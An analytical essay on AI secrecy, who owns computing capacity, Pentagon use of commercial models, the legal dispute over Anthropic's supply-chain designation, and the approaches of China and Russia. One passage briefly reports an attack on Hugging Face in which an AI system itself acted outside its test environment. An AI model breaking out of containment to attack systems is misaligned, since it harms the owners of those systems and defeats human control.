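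The administration has shown no sign of taking over the AI companies, and Trump has encouraged them to police themselves. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AI project by 2027 or 2028 could still come true, but by December 2026 the government had only a voluntary agreement and a task force.

### Walls for safety and walls for advantage

Some security measures around advanced AI are for safety. They keep a dangerous system away from people who would misuse it, or keep the system itself from acting outside its test environment. Others are for national advantage and keep a useful system from a rival. Both may use the same guards and locks, so it can be hard to tell which purpose a government has. A useful test is whether it would mind if its rival took the same measures. Americans should be pleased if Chinese companies guarded their model weights against terrorists, but they would gain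 nothing from China hiding its best methods.

The case for guarding model weights is strong. After stealing bomb designs, the Soviet Union still had to build huge plants, whereas someone who steals a model's weights skips nearly all the equivalent work and needs only the compute to run the model. A country short of chips could not run many copies at once, but a small group might need only a few.

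AI companies would have to change their security a good deal to stop a state's spies. Wiblin suggests that thieves might already have fuller access to the best American models than the American government has. Companies could guard a model's weights without shutting out legitimate users, who use the model through the company's own service and never hold the weights.

The risk of misuse is a good reason to restrict access to particular abilities. A model that can break into computer networks is useful to the people who defend them, so releasing it to them first gives them time to repair weaknesses. This justifies only a delay in wider release, because the argument no longer applies once they have made the repairs or equally capable models are freely available.

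The attack on Hugging Face raised a different problem, because the danger came from the AI system itself rather than from a thief. Better isolation of test systems would help, and it does not require a company to hide its research. Secrecy would get in the way, since the owners of the attacked systems need to know what happened.

Mark and Scher justify classifying AI research both by the danger of misuse and by the need to stay ahead of rivals. Outsiders who saw only a secrecy marking could not tell which reason applied, and officials could cite safety when their real aim was competitive advantage, much as Soviet ministries may have misused classification against one another.

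### The costs of a closed project

Outsiders would be much less able to check a secret AI project. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. The government could give a few auditors security clearance, but not the thousands of researchers and users who find faults in a public model by each trying something different with it.

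Secrecy would also slow research. Leo Szilard's complaint about need-to-know rules was most convincing for the years when the main questions about the bomb were still open. Martin and Halina, writing in about 2019, argued that AI was in a similar state, without settled principles or an agreed test of success. They also doubted that anyone would spend money on AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which cost about 30 billion in late-2010s dollars. The largest technology companies now spend far more than that on data centres every year. The point about unsettled science has held up better, since researchers still cannot fully explain how their models work.

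Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found conflicting views on secrecy. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that ideas leaked from Los Alamos despite its security. He concludes that AI researchers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be too close behind to allow much time for it. In another, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

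A closed project would probably alarm rivals. AI researchers abroad would notice at once if the Americans stopped publishing, as a Soviet physicist did with nuclear research in the 1940s. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve the American lead. According to one study in Hatz's review, this shows that a plan that locks in one country's advantage will not look fair to the others. A project that aimed openly at American dominance would have even less chance of persuading China that its secrecy was for safety.

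Secrecy can still help a government negotiate, because a rival that has not caught up may accept limits that it would later refuse. The leading state has to offer a deal before it loses its lead, however, and in 1946 the United States had about three years before the first Soviet bomb.

### Computer or bomb?

Hatz finds that critics of the nuclear comparison often point out that AI has all three features of a general-purpose technology. They add that governments would find AI harder to detect than nuclear plants, that companies develop most of it, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal before governments regulated it.

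Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will be more like nuclear weapons than the internet, because a lead of a few months could decide a war. He accepts that AI has civilian uses but says nuclear technology had them too. AI has more of them, however. Almost all the civilian benefit of nuclear fission came from power stations, which companies could wait a few years for, while millions of people already use AI at work.

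Most weapons combine an open industry with a few secret steps at the end. A stealth bomber needs electricity, steel and ordinary computers, but only its design and a few materials have to be secret. If an AI model needed much more work before it could serve as a weapon, the armed forces could buy it as they buy electricity and keep only their additions secret. If the model were dangerous without that work, the model itself would have to be secret.

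The evidence of 2026 supports guarding the models. OpenAI withheld some abilities from the public because a general model had become good at attacking networks. It would not have needed to if only a specially adapted version were dangerous. In this respect the weights of the strongest models are more like the atomic bomb, while the methods behind them and nearly all their uses are more like the computer. The Soviet Union shows what a country can lose by shutting civilians out of computing.

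The comparison with the computer suggests that how long a technology is kept secret matters as much as how strictly. Aschenbrenner's period of secrecy might be short, but he gives no date for its end. Even the brief American secrecy orders of the 1940s affected small firms into the late 1950s.

### An illustrative break-even

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much secrecy would slow AI research. If secrecy slowed a country's research by 10% for 24 months, its researchers would do 21.6 months' worth of work in that time, a loss of 2.4 months. The table shows the loss in months under other assumptions.

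| Slowdown | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

Suppose the country began six months ahead of a rival that continues its own research at the old speed. After two years of secrecy, the country's lead would shrink to 3.6 months unless the secrecy also delayed the rival. That delay would have to be 2.4 months to preserve the original lead, and longer to extend it. A rival that could only copy would slow down along with the leader, so the delay needed would be smaller.

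Theft changes the calculation because it can eliminate a lead at once. If secrecy made theft impossible, the country would be certain to keep a lead of 3.6 months. Without secrecy, it would have a six-month lead, or none if the rival stole its weights. Under these assumptions, secrecy gives a longer lead on average only if the chance of theft is above 40%. Guarding only the weights might slow research by just 2%, or about half a month over two years, and would lengthen the average lead if the chance of theft were above 8%. These figures favour the narrower measure because it slows research much less, provided that it prevents theft nearly as well.

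Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Adding 2.4 months would lengthen the first lag by 80% and the second by about a third.

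These lags are only a rough guide to how much time secrecy could gain. They measure how long others took to reach similar test scores, which depends on chips, money and talent as well as on what they could learn from the leaders. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so the lag behind a laboratory's best work may be longer. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which hiding research papers would not prevent. Both estimates predate the restricted releases of 2026, and an average over years of fairly open research cannot show how quickly a rival would catch up with a country that kept its laboratories' work secret.

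## Sharing AI models and computing capacity between armed forces and civilians

If a government guards only the weights of its country's strongest models, private companies keep the models and most of the computers that run them, so its armed forces have to buy from those companies or build their own. In the United States in 2026, the armed forces were asking private companies for access, whereas Soviet chemists and astronomers once had to ask weapons designers for computer time.

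### Who owns the computers

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, up from about 40% in 2019. The United States had about three-quarters of the total and China about 15%. The list covered only a small part of the world's AI chips, and Chinese owners have particular reason not to disclose their systems, so the national shares are less certain than the shift to private ownership.

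Governments rent much of the computing capacity they use. Amazon, Microsoft and a few other cloud companies run separate data centres for American government customers, including some that handle secret data. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Under the strategy, the department plans to get more computing capacity through partnerships with companies already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI (Department of War, 2026). In its market analysis *A Wartime Approach to AI*, GovWin IQ expects this to include new data centres on military land.

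The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, also calls for more secure computing capacity. It gave officials 90 days to plan how every national security agency would get enough. The plan had to include high-security facilities for large AI systems and a range for testing them, if Congress provided the money.

Most of the American state's own large computers are at national laboratories, which contractors run for the Energy Department. El Capitan, at the Livermore laboratory in California, does classified calculations for nuclear weapons. Tuolumne, a smaller machine of the same design, does unclassified work. Engineers can transfer programs and experience between the two far more easily than Soviet engineers could between the M-40 and the M-20.

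In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to join the laboratories' computers, data and AI models into one research platform. Less than two months later, Hegseth's strategy committed the armed forces to supporting and using the platform. The June memorandum then directed the energy secretary to develop AI for national security through the mission. Neither the strategy nor the memorandum reserves any part of the platform for civilian scientists. This may be unnecessary, since Genesis began as a science programme. However, weapons designers used most of the computing time at the Soviet Academy's Computation Centre, which was also nominally civilian.

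Civilian researchers have more secure access to the Energy Department's open machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge. INCITE, an annual competition, awards up to 60% of the time on them after outside reviewers judge the proposals. Britain gives researchers time on a few public machines. The largest in 2025, Isambard-AI in Bristol, had 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the government planned to increase total public capacity twentyfold by 2030. In the European Union, the joint programme EuroHPC buys supercomputers with member states and divides the computing time roughly according to who paid.

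These amounts are small compared with private capacity. By 2025, the Colossus data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips, more than 35 times as many as Isambard-AI. Universities can use the public machines to study AI but could hardly train a leading model on them.

### Who goes first when capacity is short

When a commercial cloud is full, the company that owns it decides who waits, usually based on price and existing contracts. The American government can override that decision with priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, which require suppliers to fill rated orders before unrated ones. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a study by Congress's audit office, explains that agencies issue the ratings through six systems for different kinds of goods and services. Computing would presumably come under the Commerce Department, which handles whatever the other agencies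 do not.

The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an order approved in August, covers how the department passes this authority to the contractors that run its laboratories. It applies in ordinary times as well as in emergencies.

Ordinary science has no comparable claim. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include energy and space programmes, but historians and chemists would seldom qualify. Even the Soviet commission of 1955 reserved 20% of computer time for unclassified work, though its members largely ignored the rule. A shortage should still do less lasting damage in the United States, because customers can pay someone to build more data centres, which Soviet civilians could not do. But data centres take a year or more to build, and very few factories can make the best chips.

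Some American legal scholars want a publicly owned cloud, partly because so few companies control the chips and data centres. They argue that a president could use the same Act to start one if Congress did not fund it. A public cloud would give civilian researchers their own computing capacity, but the government could still give military work priority unless the law said otherwise.

### Commercial models on military networks

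The American armed forces mostly use adapted versions of models that companies also sell to the public. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website for its 3 million military and civilian staff. It began with a special version of Google's Gemini which, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, could handle sensitive but unclassified information. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used the site. Fortune (2026) put the number at 1.7 million, or 57% of the staff, at the start of September. This uptake was quick compared with the 15 years the US Navy took to integrate radio, but having an account is a much smaller change than reorganising a supply depot around AI.

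New suppliers took longer to add. Hegseth's strategy requires the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was joining the site, and the Pentagon announced on 31 August, nearly seven months later, that staff were getting it. This does not show that the Pentagon missed its target, because adding a supplier is harder than updating a model already in place. It does show that a secure system can get a model much later than a public website.

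Hegseth's strategy says that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what users intend. It also favours competition between small teams over central planning, which fits the Air Force study in which firms did better when they could choose the problem.

Anthropic's AI model Claude was initially the only one available on classified networks, according to the Miami Herald. Users there reached it through Maven, a set of tools from the software company Palantir. On 1 May 2026 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements with eight other companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems.

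Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the Pentagon gave no starting date and did not say what, if anything, it was paying. In July the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that Congress had not seen the terms either. She asked for the full contracts and an explanation of why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Secret terms make it harder for outsiders to check whether all eight companies accepted the same conditions.

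The June memorandum tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and to build their own only where security or the mission rules this out. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum replaces a Biden-era one that had left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. The new memorandum also orders agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their own staff, whereas in the Soviet Union the armed forces had the best computers and civilians had to wait for them.

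Armed forces can also get a model before the public does, now that companies restrict some releases. In May, Breaking Defense mentioned reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model, which was not yet on public sale. But when armed forces run a copy of a commercial model on a classified network, they normally keep only their questions and data secret. Civilians still use the model and find its faults, and the armed forces get the improved version later.

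### The dispute with Anthropic

An army that buys its AI models also has to deal with their sellers' terms. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, and Hegseth's strategy had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days. On 3 March, after the talks failed, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, a label the government had normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Trump set a six-month deadline for phasing out Anthropic's products.

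Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that commanders could not depend on a model whose maker might object during an operation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a television interview of 20 November in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that the company's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than Anthropic's two stated objections. The two sides may have been describing different documents, such as the company's general rules and the exceptions it offered the government.

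In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and ruled that the administration had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

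Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the San Francisco case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm, though the dissenting judge thought that this law also required malice.

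Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer some questions from one agency's researchers, and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

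This reasoning could apply to almost any commercial model, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and also updates them. A government may reasonably want to know that a system will not refuse an order in combat. It could remove most of that risk by testing the exact version it is buying and controlling the updates itself, which the June memorandum requires anyway. But testing would not settle a disagreement about whether the developer's terms allow a particular operation.

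The Pentagon could also have bought from another company, as it did in May. Its contractors' products would still have contained Claude, which is the best argument for a rule that also covers suppliers. The argument against such a rule is that a company that sets an unpopular condition could lose customers who don't object to that condition, and other companies would learn to keep quiet about safety.

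Obis (2026), in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, reported in May that people across the government thought Anthropic's tools were better than its competitors' and that military users were slow to give them up. According to the interview report, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Michael said in November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

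Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it went public in November at a value of almost 2 trillion dollars. A company with so many civilian customers can refuse the military and stay in business, whereas few Soviet computer designers had any other customer.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the government. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government asked the judges on 18 November to refuse.

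### China's military-civil fusion

China has tried to join its military and civilian sectors through military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. Since 2017 he has chaired a commission to direct it. The policy encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian companies and universities, and civilians to use military research. The armed forces have published thousands of declassified patents for firms to use. But a private firm still needs a secrecy qualification to bid for classified work, so much of the separation remains, although the two sectors now have more approved ways to work together.

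A separate plan, AI Plus, covers the civilian economy. In August 2025 the government set targets for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Local officials could meet these targets by counting installations, much as Soviet managers met output targets without making real improvements.

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote about armies and electricity with Allan Dafoe, doubts that China is as good at spreading technology as many people assume. In an interview with The Wire China about his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he described separating the indicators in global science and technology indexes that measure the capacity to invent from those that measure the capacity to spread inventions. China ranked around tenth in the world on the first group, but its average rank on the second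 was closer to the forties. Its universities had much weaker links with industry than American ones.

Ding also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States. Ding set the bar low to show how many places can train ordinary AI engineers. The count leaves out training within companies and predates AI Plus. It also covers the whole economy, so it cannot isolate the effect of military-civil fusion. Ding grants that China does well where the government can order a technology and pay for it, as with high-speed rail, or where consumers can adopt it cheaply, as with mobile payments.

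Ding says Chinese leaders, including Xi, also cite past industrial revolutions as a reason to compete in AI, but have drawn the wrong lesson from them by concentrating on leading industries and breakthroughs. He says the government has met its research spending targets far more reliably than its education targets.

American officials have also cited China's policy of military-civil fusion to justify restricting chip exports, because a civilian buyer might pass the chips on to the armed forces. In the 1970s the Soviet Union could get some American computers by letting Western inspectors see who used them. A country that advertises how closely its civilian and military sectors work together can give sellers less assurance that civilian buyers will keep the technology from the armed forces.

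### Russia's military "sovereign" AI

Russia has instead put military uses first. Vladimir Putin began speaking of "sovereign artificial intelligence" in November 2024, after a Russian technologist told him that foreign chatbots were influencing the young. *“Sovereign” Means Military*, an article by T-invariant, a science news site critical of the war, argues that the programme's real priority is weapons. The programme may have more than one purpose, since the term arose from concern about chatbots, but the article gives a good deal of evidence about the shortages behind the programme.

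Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, companies such as Yandex and the bank Sber bought American chips freely, and Sber could draw extra capacity from Microsoft's cloud. Sanctions ended most of this. Small trading firms now smuggle chips into Russia, including fairly advanced Nvidia ones, though older models are easier to get because so many are in circulation. T-invariant concludes that Russia has a built-in lag of two to three years, and that smuggling fails for very large orders because they attract the attention of sanctions enforcers.

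T-invariant estimates that Russia was spending about 100 billion dollars a year on the war. The companies behind Stargate, a private American data-centre project, announced plans to spend 500 billion dollars over five years, the same annual rate. Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova, who heads an AI institute at Moscow State University, has said that Russia follows trends in large-scale computing rather than setting them. She prefers a "more pragmatic approach", applied mainly to drones and the oil and gas industry.

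An AI program that recognises the terrain can guide a drone when jamming has cut its radio link or satellite navigation, and it needs less computing power than a chatbot. At the time of the article, however, most drones at the front did not use AI. The chips cost thousands of dollars each, and they arrived irregularly and in slightly different versions, which made steady production almost impossible. Ukraine could buy the same chips openly if it had the money.

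The drone effort began largely outside the state. Volunteers and private donors assembled many of the early drones and trained operators, sometimes over the objections of field commanders. The defence ministry has since been absorbing this work into a new branch of the armed forces. It had reason to, since up to a third of the drones in some large shipments failed to launch or crashed immediately. But if it also shuts out the volunteers who know what works at the front, it will repeat the Soviet mistake in a field where civilians had been ahead.

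Russia's choice makes sense for a country at war with little money for AI. It resembles Soviet computing at its best, which focused on a few urgent tasks for a customer with clear requirements. But guided drones, like the munitions that worried Ogarkov, use large quantities of electronics, and Russia has no civilian AI-chip industry to supply them.

### Is the best model or the widest use more important?

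Ding divides technological change into invention, the first practical application, and diffusion. He thinks governments pay too much attention to the first two. In the late nineteenth century, Britain and Germany led the United States in important areas of science, but the Americans overtook them economically because they spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, from sewing machines to bicycles. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, but it never caught up with the United States because its businesses adopted computers more slowly and it trained too few software engineers.

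By this argument, the country with the best AI model could still fall behind one with slightly worse models and far more people who can use them. Ding's example of such a person is Yuan Wenkai, a graduate of an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong who manages automation for a warehouse company. Yuan will probably not invent a new kind of AI, but Ding thinks countries need many people like him.

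One objection is that his cases all involve technologies that took decades to spread, whereas AI can do research on AI. A country whose models speed up its own laboratories might pull so far ahead that later diffusion elsewhere would hardly matter. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart, and research doubles in speed once a country's models reach a certain level. The leader is six months of work ahead when it reaches that level. When the rival reaches it six months later, the leader is twelve months of work ahead, measured at the old rate.

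From then on both countries work at the doubled speed, so the rival remains six months behind, but the gap in what their models can do has doubled. Whether the lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do in those six months. If it can disable the rival's data centres or cut off its chips, it may never have to worry about diffusion. But six months is very little time if it has to reorganise thousands of factories and supply depots to benefit.

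AI might also weaken Ding's argument by making diffusion easier. He treats trained people as the scarce resource, but a small firm that cannot hire an engineer may be able to use a model for some of the work. This would help most in countries where firms have access to good models, so countries would lose more by keeping models secret. It would also make Ding's measures of university talent less useful for predicting who gains.

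The objection is strongest for tasks that need few users. A few hundred specialists with a very capable model could attack computer networks without help from the wider economy, just as a small group of Soviet engineers was able to hit a warhead over Kazakhstan. Ding's argument is stronger for supply, maintenance, command and weapons production, which make up most of what armed forces do.

### Three ways to divide capacity

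A state can own separate computers for its armed forces, reserve shares of computing capacity used by several groups, or buy what it needs on the market. The table compares these options, assuming the armed forces always keep their own data on secure networks.

| Design | Secrecy | Speed of adoption | Dependence on private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate state capacity | Highest, and can hide how much the state is doing | Slowest, because the state must fund, build and update it | Low in daily use, but the state still buys chips and usually models |
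| Reserved shares of shared capacity | Moderate, since secret and open users need separate machines or networks | Moderate, depending on who allots the time | Moderate, or high if a company owns the machines |
| Purchase from the market | Lowest for the model, adequate for military data | Fastest | Highest, including on terms of use |

Separate computing capacity suits nuclear weapons work, which has few users and relies on secret calculations. It suits general military work less well, because computers age quickly and a closed group of users finds fewer faults. Owning a data centre does not make a state independent if the chips come from abroad, as Russia has found. A state that owned all its computers but rented the AI model would still face the kind of dispute the Pentagon had with Anthropic, while one that trained its own model would have to spend about as much as the largest companies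 to keep up.

A reserved share works only if those who allot the time have reason to respect it. The Soviet commission of 1955 was made up of the largest users of the time it allotted. INCITE's reviewers come from outside, and scientists know in advance how much time the competition will award. An American law on Genesis or a public cloud could copy INCITE's arrangement and also limit how far a defence priority can cut into the civilian share. Without such a limit, a rated order could take the reserved hours when civilians had the most trouble finding computing time elsewhere.

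Companies can also share their capacity with the armed forces. Under a scheme from the 1950s, American airlines promise aircraft to the armed forces for emergencies in return for government business in peacetime. Cloud companies could make a similar promise. This would give the armed forces extra computing capacity in a war without leaving it idle in peacetime, which was the sensible part of Kitov's plan. But the companies would have to prepare secure facilities in advance, because they could not make an ordinary data centre fit for secret work in a few days.

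Buying from the market gets new models to soldiers soonest, and civilian customers pay most of the development costs. The Pentagon has tried to limit the dependence this creates by signing up several suppliers, and Hegseth's strategy requires systems whose parts another company can replace. These measures help when a company raises its price or withdraws, but they help less when one model is clearly better than the rest, as Claude's military users thought, because a compatible replacement may still do the job worse.

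The American government already uses all three designs, so its practical choice is how much separate capacity to keep as a backup to the models it buys. Trump allowed six months for replacing Claude, which gives a rough idea of how long it takes to change suppliers. A reserve that could keep the most urgent military work going for that long would protect the armed forces in a dispute with one company, and it would be far smaller and cheaper than a state version of the whole industry.
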